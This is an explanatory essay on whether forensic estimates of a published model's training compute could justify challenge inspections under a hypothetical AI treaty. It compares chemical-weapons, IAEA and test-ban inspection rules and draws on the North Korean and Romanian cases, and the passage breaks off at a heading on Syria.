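# Forensic model evidence as grounds for challenge inspections under AI agreements

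## What a challenge inspection is and why a finished AI model might prompt one

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit by international inspectors to a site in one state, requested by another state that suspects a breach of an arms control agreement. The best-known example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request an inspection of any place on another member's territory. Some proposed agreements on artificial intelligence would include similar inspections. They would limit how much computation a developer may use to train one AI model, and let inspectors enter a data centre where another party suspects a breach of the limit.

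In nuclear and chemical arms control, suspicion of a violation has usually started with satellite photographs, intercepted messages, defectors or physical samples. AI adds another possible source, because many developers publish their models. Anyone who downloads a finished model can study it for months without going near the machines that trained it, and may conclude that its training exceeded the agreed limit. No AI agreement with inspection rights is in force, so nobody has yet had to decide whether such a conclusion could justify a demand to enter a building. Arms control has a long record on inspections, but applying that record to AI is inference.

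### Training, weights and compute caps

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's text to produce a reply. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), measure how badly it predicts each next token, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error.

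All of this is arithmetic, and the total number of arithmetic operations is the model's training compute. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, one that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

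Anyone with the file can count the weights. The file doesn't record the number of training tokens, so analysts have to infer it or estimate the compute another way.

A compute cap is a limit on training compute in an agreement. Compute appeals to treaty drafters because a very large training run needs a very large installation, which is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a real run, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. Compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, but dangerous capability is much harder to write into a treaty as a number. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told US developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

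An agreement could forbid training runs above the cap, or allow them if the state declares them. A declaration is a formal statement to the treaty body, and for a training run it would presumably give the developer, the site, the dates and the compute. An undeclared run is a run above the cap that the responsible state did not declare. The state did not necessarily lie, because the developer may have hidden the run from the government. In this respect, AI is rather different from a nuclear weapons programme.

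### Routine, special and challenge inspections

Existing treaties rely mostly on routine inspections to check what states declare. Inspectors visit sites that the state has declared, on terms both sides agreed in advance, and compare what they find with what the state reported. They might count fuel assemblies at a nuclear reactor, or compare usage logs with the declared training runs at a data centre. Because the state chooses which sites to declare, routine inspections are unlikely to catch a developer who trains a model in an undeclared building.

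The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can also ask for a special inspection. It can do this when it judges that the information a state has supplied, including the state's explanations, is inadequate for the agency to do its job. The agency itself initiates the request and judges whether the evidence is good enough to make it.

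A challenge inspection starts when a rival government becomes suspicious, names a site, declared or not, and demands that inspectors go there within hours or days. Treaties differ on who can then block the request.

An accusing state usually relies in part on its national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, and is often reluctant to reveal how it got its information. When the evidence comes from a finished open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has put online, the raw material is public. The accuser can publish its analysis, third countries can repeat it, and the accused can look for mistakes. The analysis may still be wrong, but other governments don't have to take a rival's word for it.

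### Model M

In a hypothetical case, State A has accepted a compute cap of 10^26 FLOP. A developer there releases Model M, an open-weight dense model with 500 billion parameters. Analysts abroad download and study the model, and estimate that its training used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the cap. State A has declared no training run of that size. Another party to the agreement now wants a data centre in State A inspected.

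Under the rule of thumb, training a model with 500 billion weights takes about 3 × 10^12 operations per token, so Model M would have reached the cap after roughly 33 trillion tokens. An estimate of 4 × 10^26 FLOP implies that the developer continued to about 133 trillion. The model would take up the same disk space in either case, about a terabyte at the usual two bytes per weight, so the dispute will be about how long training went on rather than the model's size. The analysts' figure would have to be too high by a factor of four for Model M to be within the limit. Whether that margin is comfortable depends on how accurately outsiders can estimate compute.

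The scale of the alleged run helps the accuser a little. On the same assumptions about chips, training with 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would have taken about 116,000 H100s, which would have required either one large site or several sites running at once.

### Three separate questions

The request to inspect raises three questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- Did the training of Model M exceed the cap?
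- Who trained it, and where?
- Is the evidence enough to demand entry to a particular site?

Whether the training exceeded the cap is a technical question about the model. The training used a definite amount of compute, measured in FLOP, even if outsiders can only estimate it. Model forensics (analysis of the model's weights and outputs) is most useful for this question.

The developer in State A released Model M, but that does not establish who trained it or where. The developer may have started from another company's weights and done only the last stage itself. It may also have rented computers abroad, which is a current concern in export control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas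 data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. If the developer trained Model M on rented computers abroad, inspectors could search every data centre in State A and find nothing. Depending on how the drafters assigned responsibility for runs abroad, State A might not have been the party required to declare the run. The date matters too, because a run that finished before the agreement took effect may break no rule.

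Whether the evidence justifies entry is a question of law and policy that technical certainty does not settle. If the developer admitted that Model M took 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the accuser would have its breach, or something close to one, but still would not know which site to ask to inspect. If instead the compute estimate were shaky but a new and very power-hungry data centre stood next to the developer's offices, the accuser would have a weaker case that the developer broke the cap, but may well have a stronger one for inspecting that building.

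### Opening an inspection and finding a violation

Opening an inspection requires less convincing evidence than finding a violation. Lawyers call the level of evidence required for a given step a standard of proof. In United States criminal law, for example, a judge can issue a search warrant on probable cause, but a jury may convict only if it has no reasonable doubt. If the police needed enough evidence for a conviction before they could search a house, there would be little point in searching it.

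The argument for requiring less evidence to open an inspection than to find a violation is that a mistaken inspection does less harm. A treaty body that wrongly finds a violation may bring sanctions on an innocent state or wreck the agreement. If it wrongly sends inspectors, they disrupt work, embarrass the state and expose some of its secrets, but then they leave and the state can say it had nothing to hide. Wrongly refusing to send them leaves an undeclared training run undiscovered and leads others to expect that they can do the same without being caught.

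If the standard of evidence is low, a state could request inspections in order to spy or harass. This problem is probably worse for AI than for chemical plants. A data centre that trains leading models may hold the weights of unreleased models and the methods used to train them, and a competitor would pay a great deal to see either. Governments may also run military work on the same machines. Managed access, which limits what inspectors see, can reduce the exposure but is unlikely to eliminate it. The accuser should therefore have to present some evidence, and the agreement's drafters can choose how much.

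Evidence can justify an inspection without proving a breach. The fact that a compute estimate isn't proof is therefore no reason for State A to refuse a visit, and winning the right to inspect doesn't partly prove the accuser's case. For Model M, an estimate of four times the cap with a wide margin of error looks like poor grounds for a finding of breach but decent grounds for clarification, a formal request that State A explain itself by a deadline. As grounds for entry, the estimate is stronger than it is for a finding but weaker than it is for clarification.

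### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are the obvious first parties to any such agreement, but they are far from reaching one. They held their first governmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* recounts that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

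The United States and China resumed contact in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described a first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington for a summit that closed without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on the summit's last day. The two governments did announce a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, but neither gained any inspection rights. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House put the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council put it "in November 2026".

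Even the incident channel is vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In the same article, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the aim is for each government to be able to warn the other quickly when its own country's models cause a serious incident. That design depends on the side with the problem choosing to report it, and a government hiding an undeclared run would stay silent. Either government might one day use the channel to ask for clarification about something like Model M, though neither has proposed that use.

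Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. At the meeting, Trump spoke against global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, in an interview covered by AsiaOne, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then narrowed this to "major military actions". He did not say whether the dialogue had convened or whether anyone had exchanged testing methods, and both remain unclear as of early December 2026.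 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work.

Researchers are slightly further along than the diplomats. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims". A cap of 10^26 FLOP is one such claim. According to the paper, the available methods of checking vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where most of the unfinished business concerns tariffs.

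## What treaties require of an inspection request, and who can block it

Whether the dispute over Model M led to an inspection would depend on the agreement's rules, and its drafters could borrow from three main texts. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, lets a state demand an inspection that only a large majority of other states can block. Under IAEA safeguards agreements, the agency itself asks for extra access. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which is not in force, lets a state request an inspection, but the request must win a vote before the inspection can go ahead. None of the three sets a numerical threshold for the evidence.

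### What a chemical weapons request has to contain

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages member states to seek clarification before requesting a challenge inspection, but does not require it. The requesting state must keep its request within the scope of the Convention, refrain from "unfounded" requests, and supply "all appropriate information on the basis of which a concern has arisen".

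The list of contents is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which forms Part X of its Verification Annex. A request must give at least:

- the state that would receive the inspectors, and their point of entry
- the size and type of the site
- the provisions at issue, the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach, and the information behind the suspicion
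- the name of the observer whom the accuser wants to send along

The accuser can send the exact location after the request, but must do so in time for the Director-General, who runs the treaty organisation's staff, to pass it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. Until then the accused state may not know that inspectors are coming, unless it sits on the organisation's Executive Council and hears of the request there.

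The accuser can give the location later but must eventually provide it, and it has to be precise. Part X calls for a site diagram tied to geographic coordinates, to the nearest second if possible, which is about 30 metres on the ground. The requested perimeter must run at least ten metres outside any building. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* likewise defines an inspection site as a place "specifically defined" in the request or a similar document.

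"All appropriate information" is much vaguer. Less than three weeks after the Convention entered into force, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers it, adopted some examples. The OPCW's *Notification Formats in Challenge Inspection* (1997) suggests that an accuser could give the kind of breach, the chemicals or equipment and their amounts, the period, the type of facility, the extent of the activity and any chemical signatures coming from the site. Apart from those signatures, the examples mostly describe what the accuser suspects rather than provide evidence for it. They are also "neither comprehensive nor prescriptive", so no particular item is compulsory or automatically enough.

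The Director-General checks only whether the request meets the formal requirements. His standard reply has two boxes, one saying that it does and that preparations are under way, and the other saying that it doesn't and that he needs certain missing information. Neither lets him reject a request because the evidence is weak. Under Article IX, he should also help the requesting state complete the form if necessary.

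### Blocking an inspection under the CWC

Once the request arrives, the Executive Council, made up of 41 member governments, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Article IX requires a three-quarter majority "of all its members" to block an inspection, and bars both the accuser and the accused from taking part in the decision.

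Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, because three quarters of the Council's 41 members is 30.75. The fraction applies to all members, so the threshold stays at 31 even when the two disputing states sit on the Council and cannot vote. In that case 39 governments can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them decline to vote against it. If only one of the disputing states is a member, ten governments have to decline, and if neither is, eleven. Abstaining or being absent helps the accuser as much as voting for the inspection.

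The Council may have to vote without knowing where the inspectors are going, because its 12 hours to vote start when it receives the request, and the accusing state might not yet have sent the site's coordinates.

Article IX obliges states to refrain from unfounded requests, but "unfounded" is not among the grounds for blocking one. A government that found the evidence honest but unconvincing would have no proper reason to vote against the inspection. The CWC therefore has no standard of proof in the usual sense, such as a probability or the phrase "reasonable suspicion". In practice, the evidence is good enough unless 31 governments are willing to call the request frivolous, abusive or out of scope.

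The Director-General then issues the inspectors' mandate, which must conform to the request, so the inspection will be narrow if the accuser describes its suspicion narrowly.

After the inspection, the Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether a breach occurred, whether the request was within scope and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must examine whether the accuser should bear some of the cost. The OPCW's *Illustrative List of Objective Indicators* (1997) suggests factors to consider when judging abuse, including whether any information in the request proved false, what information about the site was available beforehand, what came of any earlier attempt at clarification, and how many fruitless requests the same state had already made against the same site. A footnote allows the Council to use the same indicators when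 it votes on whether to block an inspection. A fruitless inspection isn't in itself an abuse, so an accuser that was wrong in good faith faces little risk of a penalty.

### Special inspections by the IAEA

Governments have no equivalent right to demand an IAEA inspection of a rival. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, based on a model text called INFCIRC/153. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written by former IAEA safeguards chief Olli Heinonen for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have separate, voluntary agreements. The United States and China are among the five, so neither has taken on the obligations that other states accept.

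Paragraph 73 of the model text allows a special inspection when the state's information, including the results of routine inspections, is "not adequate" for the agency's work. If a satellite photographs an unexplained building with heavy cooling equipment, the agency doesn't have to conclude that the building houses a reactor. The agency only has to find that the state's declarations and explanations leave it unable to do its job. An outside accusation therefore matters mainly because it can expose a gap in the accused state's account.

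Other governments can influence the process but don't control it. According to UNIDIR, finding clandestine nuclear sites usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA lacks, so the agency considers intelligence from states and open-source material alongside its own inspectors' findings. If this information is inconsistent, the inspected state first gets a chance to explain.

If the explanation fails, paragraph 77 requires the agency and the state to consult at once. The agency may then obtain access to additional "information or locations" with the state's agreement. A state that disagrees can take the question to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states (Heinonen, *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, 2010). The dispute may also go to an arbitral tribunal of three, and each side has 30 days to name its arbitrator.

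Paragraph 18 lets the Board avoid that delay. If the Board decides, on a report from the Director General, that some action by the state is essential and urgent for verifying that nobody has diverted nuclear material, it can call on the state to act without delay, whether or not a dispute procedure is under way. This decision needs only a simple majority of those voting. But the model text gives the Board no deadline and no means of forcing the state to grant access. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has been diverted, and report this to the UN Security Council.

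The model text contains no penalty for a frivolous request because states do not make the requests. If a government gave the agency bad intelligence, the agency would presumably be less receptive to it next time, but these provisions would not let the Board suspend that government's rights or charge it.

### Winning approval under the test ban treaty

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its inspection rules have therefore never bound anyone, but they show what governments could agree on.

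Any member may request an inspection, as under the CWC, but Article IV restricts the evidence. The request must rest on data from the International Monitoring System, on technical information that a state's national technical means collected consistently with international law, or on both. The International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of stations that detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive material. On a plain reading, a defector's story or a newspaper investigation would not be enough on its own.

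The US commentary on *Article IV* says that some negotiators wanted to exclude national technical means because states with better satellites and sensors would use them in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted on including them and won. In its commentary, the term includes, but is not limited to, satellites, ships, aircraft and nationally owned seismic stations.

A request for a nuclear test inspection must meet more demanding requirements than one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires the requesting state to give the estimated coordinates and time of the suspected explosion, with a possible margin of error for each, and to mark the boundaries of the area to be inspected on a map. The state must also provide all the data behind the request and report the results of any attempt at clarification, or explain why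 it made none.

The Director-General tells the accused state about the request within six hours and immediately asks it for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, which leaves about a day to consider a last-minute reply. The US commentary on *Article IV* points out that the accused state has a reason to answer promptly, because the Council can vote without waiting for its reply. If the Council approves, the inspectors must reach the country within six days of the original request.

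Approval takes at least 30 votes in a Council of 51. The accuser and the accused may join the debate but cannot vote. According to the same commentary, some governments favoured a "red-light" process, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the Council stopped it, as under the CWC. Others wanted a "green-light" process, in which the Council had to approve the inspection, and some of them wanted a two-thirds majority. The treaty adopted the green-light process with a threshold between a bare majority of 26 and the two-thirds majority of 34.

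Once an inspection is under way, the burden of winning a vote shifts to its opponents. The inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, or 26 governments, votes to end it.

The penalties are harsher than those in the CWC. If the Council refuses a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must consider penalizing the accuser. It can make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or to serve on the Council. These penalties do not apply to an accuser that simply fails to get 30 votes.

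### How much difference the voting rule makes

The voting rule can decide whether an inspection happens, even when governments are divided in much the same way. Suppose both disputing states sit on the Council and the other members split roughly evenly. Under the CWC, 13 governments support the inspection, 13 oppose it and 13 abstain. The inspection goes ahead because its opponents are 18 votes short of blocking it. Under the test ban treaty, 17 support it, 16 oppose it and 16 abstain, and it does not go ahead because its supporters are 13 votes short of approving it.

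An accused state can stop a chemical weapons inspection only by persuading 31 governments to vote against it within 12 hours. A nuclear test inspection is easier to block because it fails if 20 of the 49 voting governments don't vote for it. A large trading power would find it fairly easy to secure those 20. Many governments that would never call a serious technical analysis frivolous might still prefer not to offend the United States or China.

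The argument for requiring an approving vote is that it lets governments consider how good the evidence is. Under the CWC's rule, nobody does this before the inspectors set out, because the Director-General checks the form of the request and the Council looks for abuse. That omission matters if the evidence is an estimate with a wide margin of error. But an approving vote doesn't require governments to consider the evidence, and they may well decide based on their relations with the accused state instead.

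The main differences are these:

| | CWC | IAEA safeguards | CTBT (not in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any member state | The agency itself | Any member state |
| What the request must show | "All appropriate information" behind the concern, and a precisely located site | That the state's information is not adequate for the agency's work | Monitoring System data or technical information from national means, with coordinates and time |
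| Who filters | Director-General checks form; 31 of 41 Council members can block | Agency judges first; Board decides if the state refuses and the need is urgent | Director-General checks form; 30 of 51 Council members must approve |
| Deadline for the decision | 12 hours | None fixed | 96 hours |
| Price of abuse | Possibly a share of the inspection's cost | None in the model text | Possibly preparation costs, and suspension of the right to request inspections or serve on the Council |

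### Model M under the chemical weapons rules

Drafters of an AI agreement could copy any of these treaties, replacing the hidden weapon with an undeclared training run. A request based on evidence from Model M would have quite different chances of leading to an inspection depending on which treaty they chose.

Under an AI treaty copied from the CWC, the analysts' finding would fill in most of the request form. The accused is State A, and the suspected breach is a training run above the cap that it did not declare. Failure to declare is a standard complaint, and the OPCW lists "omission of declarations" among its examples. The information behind the suspicion is the published analysis. The estimate also gives a rough idea of the site's size and type, since it implies one or several very large data centres. Once the requesting state added a point of entry and an observer's name, the Director-General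 would have to pass the request on his first check, which is for completeness. The estimate's margin of error would not affect that decision, whether it was 20 percent or a factor of ten.

The accuser then has to supply the coordinates, but it cannot get them from the compute estimate, which fits every sufficiently large data centre equally well. Unless other evidence ties Model M to a particular building, the request would fail even if everyone accepted the analysis.

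An accuser might guess the site and name the developer's largest known data centre. The request would probably go ahead, because State A would need 31 governments to reject it, and some of them could have reproduced its technical basis themselves. State A's better argument is that the evidence concerns the model and not the building. The OPCW's indicators of abuse partly support this argument, since they include the information available about the inspected site beforehand. If the first guess failed, the accuser could try the next data centre on its list. The indicator about repeated requests covers only requests against the same site, but the list of indicators is open-ended, so the Council could still treat the pattern as an abuse.

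If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser's position would depend on how it had presented its case. Saying that the weights proved a run at that particular site would count as false information, but giving an estimate that proved too high would not, in any ordinary sense, if the estimate came with an honest margin of error. A careful accuser would therefore state its uncertainty, and doing so would not hurt its request because these rules set no threshold that the estimate must meet.

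### Model M under the IAEA's rules

Rules modelled on the IAEA's would suit this kind of evidence better. The accusing government, or the analysts themselves, would send the work to the inspection agency, which would compare Model M with the training runs that State A had declared. If no declared run could plausibly have produced the model, the agency would ask State A to explain. The agency would only have to decide whether State A's declarations and explanations accounted adequately for a model that anyone can download, not whether the run exceeded the cap. An uncertain estimate can support that judgement because it is often enough to show that something needs explaining.

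Paragraph 77 also helps when the location to inspect is unknown. It lets the agency seek additional information as well as additional locations, so the agency could ask for the developer's training records before choosing a building. Both of the other treaties require the accuser to say at the outset where the inspectors should go.

This process is weak because it depends on State A's agreement or, failing that, on the Board. State A could object that nothing about Model M is urgent, since its training is over and its weights are already public. The agency might reply that the developer could delete its records, or that the same machines were now training a larger successor. These are sensible arguments, but a Board that wanted to avoid a confrontation could easily side with State A. And if State A were a permanent member of the Security Council, it would have little reason to worry about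 a report to the Council, because it could veto any sanctions.

### Model M under the test ban treaty's rules

If an AI agreement copied the test ban treaty's rules, the first obstacle would be whether the evidence was admissible. An analysis of downloaded weights does not come from an international monitoring network, and if a university group did the work, it is not obviously a product of national technical means. The accusing government could have its own laboratory repeat the analysis. It could then reasonably argue that the result qualifies, given the broad interpretation of the term in the US commentary on *Article IV*. It would also have little trouble meeting the condition about international law, since it had only downloaded a public file. State A would reply that "national technical means" refers to satellites and sensors. Drafters who want model forensics to count under a closed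 list of evidence should name it in the list.

The required coordinates would be harder to supply under an AI agreement than they are for nuclear tests. A seismic network locates and times an explosion from the same signals that reveal it, so an accuser with good seismic evidence can usually supply the coordinates too. Model forensics yields something like the scale of a training run, but not its location. The test ban treaty does not require much precision, since the inspection area may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, which makes sense for a search of remote desert. In an AI agreement, an area that large could include the data centres of several competing companies, and governments are unlikely to accept that.

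If the request survived all this, it would still need 30 votes. The delegates would have four days to assess a contested statistical estimate, and State A's reply might not arrive until the third. A government that didn't understand the dispute could justify abstaining, which would help State A.

### An agreement between two states

The voting rules above assume a treaty with many members. An agreement between only the United States and China would have no third states to form a council, and both the CWC and the test ban treaty bar the accuser and the accused from voting. If the drafters copied either treaty's rule, nobody could vote, so every request would go ahead under the CWC's rule and fail under the test ban treaty's.

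A two-party agreement would therefore need another way to limit weak requests. One option is a yearly quota, which the United States and the Soviet Union used for short-notice inspections of declared missile sites under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. No outside body would have to judge the evidence beforehand. The accuser would decide whether its case about Model M and its guess about the building justified using one of that year's inspections.

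## How inspection powers have been used, and why some never were

Governments and agencies have made very little use of these rules. According to Crail's *U.S. Seeks IAEA Leverage in Syria Probe*, the IAEA had turned to special inspections only twice by 2010, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea in 1993. There seem to have been no cases since. No member of the CWC appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. The North Korean case is the closest precedent for the dispute over Model M, because it began with a laboratory result that did not match what the state had declared.

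### Plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. That May it sent the IAEA an initial report listing its nuclear material and installations. One of the installations was a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon for reprocessing, which means dissolving used reactor fuel and separating the plutonium from the waste. North Korea said it had run the plant once, in 1990, on damaged fuel rods from a small reactor, and had obtained a small quantity of plutonium.

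Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, described what happened next in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). He had visited North Korea in May 1992 and asked whether its engineers had tested the process in a pilot plant. They said they had gone straight from an experiment with a few grams in the 1970s to building the full plant. His inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste, and by July the results no longer fitted this story.

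Plutonium comes in several isotopes, which are variants with different atomic weights, and their proportions shift the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Reprocessing does not change those proportions, and it always leaves a trace of plutonium in the waste. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should therefore match, but the samples from Yongbyon did not. The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown the inspectors. Blix compared the samples to "two gloves which don't match" and said that there should be two more gloves somewhere. The analyses also suggested several reprocessing runs, while North Korea admitted to one.

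The analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. A few grams might be left over from an experiment, but the IAEA assumes a state could make a bomb from eight kilograms, according to UNIDIR. The discrepancy might also have had an innocent explanation. Blix told the Council that reporting mistakes are common and that inspectors normally clear them up by looking more closely. In North Korea they cleared up some minor ones, but the major ones remained.

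### How the agency found two sites to name

A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, so the agency had little hope of finding the plutonium itself. The waste is much harder to hide. Blix estimated that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the eight kilograms for one bomb would leave about 1,600 cubic metres, well over half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

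A third party told the IAEA about places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. Blix did not name the third party, but it was almost certainly the United States. In September 1992 North Korea let two agency officials see two sites. They concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency did not pursue it further. The other was a building under military control. Their hosts said it had one storey, and the officials saw only military equipment inside.

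The IAEA later obtained satellite photographs taken during the building's construction. They showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, whose layout strongly suggested a nuclear waste store. The two officials had quite possibly stood directly above what they were looking for. Photographs from that autumn showed another site at Yongbyon being buried under earth, the road to it being erased, and trees and shrubs being planted. The layout of this site closely resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the IAEA already knew about.

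So one of the first two leads was wrong, and the visit to the other site proved nothing because the visitors didn't know it had a basement. Inspectors looking for traces of a training run could easily make the same mistake if they entered a data centre without knowing which part mattered.

### From questions to a formal demand

The agency made requests for about seven months before it demanded anything. It took more samples, requested operating records and put its questions to North Korean officials. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December 1992, Blix asked the minister of atomic energy to let his staff return to the building, see the buried site and take samples at both. He presented this as a visit under an earlier invitation because he thought North Korea would find it easier to accept and "less dramatic than a special inspection". The minister replied that taking samples on such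 a visit would not be "normal". He didn't refuse the request, but he didn't agree to it in his later cables either.

On 9 January 1993 the agency first referred to the special inspection articles, and later that month a senior team went to Pyongyang. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea told the team the sites were military and had no nuclear purpose, and complained that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The team answered that the samples, together with information from North Korea itself, had cast doubt on the initial report. Given that doubt, the agency could not ignore what it knew about the two sites.

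An inspection team then spent nearly two weeks in further discussions without resolving the main inconsistencies. On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection. His cable came with a list of the inconsistencies and asked for historical records and access to the two sites.

The agency's Board took up the matter on 22 February. In a closed session, the staff explained the sample results and showed the satellite photographs to the member governments. On 25 February the Board decided, without a vote, that access was "essential and urgent", and told Blix to report back within a month. North Korea replied that it could not consider receiving inspectors during a joint American and South Korean military exercise. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards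 agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

Blix reported to the Board that North Korea was in breach because it had refused to cooperate and give access. The evidence therefore only had to justify the request for access. The Board did not have to find that North Korea had hidden plutonium, so it never had to decide whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

Blix also argued in his briefing that a state could not keep inspectors out merely by calling its sites military if there was "prima facie evidence of nuclear and safeguards relevance of the sites". Prima facie evidence is strong enough to require an answer, though a good answer could still defeat it. Blix required the evidence to show only that the two sites were relevant to the agency's work. On his account, an inspector needs a specific reason to look in a particular building but doesn't need to know what is inside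 it.

North Korea never allowed the special inspection. When the Security Council called on it to comply in May 1993, it rejected the resolution as interference. According to Blix's report on the following months, in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), North Korea let inspectors service the agency's monitoring equipment but kept rejecting the special inspection, and wanted talks to deal mainly with "the Agency's injustice". In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented the agency from reconstructing the reactor's history. An IAEA fact sheet that follows the case to January 2003 concludes that the agency had never been able to verify North Korea's initial report. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

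### What the Korean case implies for Model M

The samples gave the agency a reason to doubt North Korea's declaration, but they could not show where the missing material was. The photographs showed where to look, although on their own they proved little more than that something was buried there. North Korea then gave poor answers for months, which made it reasonable for the agency to demand entry. Without the samples, the agency would have had a much weaker reply to the complaint that it was acting on a hostile government's intelligence.

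The compute estimate for Model M serves the same purpose as the waste samples from North Korea, but other governments can check it more easily. The IAEA could sample the waste only because North Korea had let its inspectors into the plant, which other governments could not visit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) judged that the United States would almost certainly never have gained access. With Model M's weights public, governments would not have to rely on one agency's laboratory results or on a closed briefing about them.

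The estimate for Model M is weaker than the plutonium evidence on quantity. North Korea had to declare all its plutonium, so an undeclared amount of any size made its report incomplete. Blix could be unsure of the amount by a factor of a thousand and still be confident that something was missing. If the estimate for Model M were four times too high, there would be no breach. Drafters could require states to declare much smaller runs, so that even an uncertain estimate could show that a declaration was missing.

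The estimate is also weaker evidence of location. The Korean samples came from a known plant whose waste was bulky and awkward to move, so the search started in the surrounding complex. There is no such starting point in Model M's weights, so the accuser would need other evidence of where to look, as the satellite photographs provided in the Korean case.

State A could also repeat North Korea's objection to third-party information. If a rival's intelligence service identified the data centre, the best reply would be the one the IAEA gave, that the doubt arose independently and the intelligence only helped to locate its source. A government that presented its intelligence first and added the model analysis afterwards would find it harder to give that reply.

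### Romania invited the inspectors

Romania's special inspection was much calmer. In May 1992 its new government reported that the previous one had secretly carried out laboratory-scale reprocessing research in December 1985, and asked the IAEA to inspect. According to UNIDIR, the Director General told the Board in June that Romania had broken its obligations, although an earlier account by Heinonen dates the report to September. The Board adopted no resolution and had the case reported to the Security Council only "for information purposes".

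No one had to weigh the evidence, because Romania had reported itself. The new government had good reason to do so, since the violation was committed under the dictatorship that Romanians had overthrown, and an inspection would show that the programme was over. State A might report itself for similar reasons after a change of government, or if it learned that a developer had deceived it about Model M. But the Romanian case does not show how much evidence would justify entering a site against a state's wishes. The only cases that help with that question are North Korea and those in which the agency could have requested an inspection but chose not to.

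### Syria, where the agency never invoked the power

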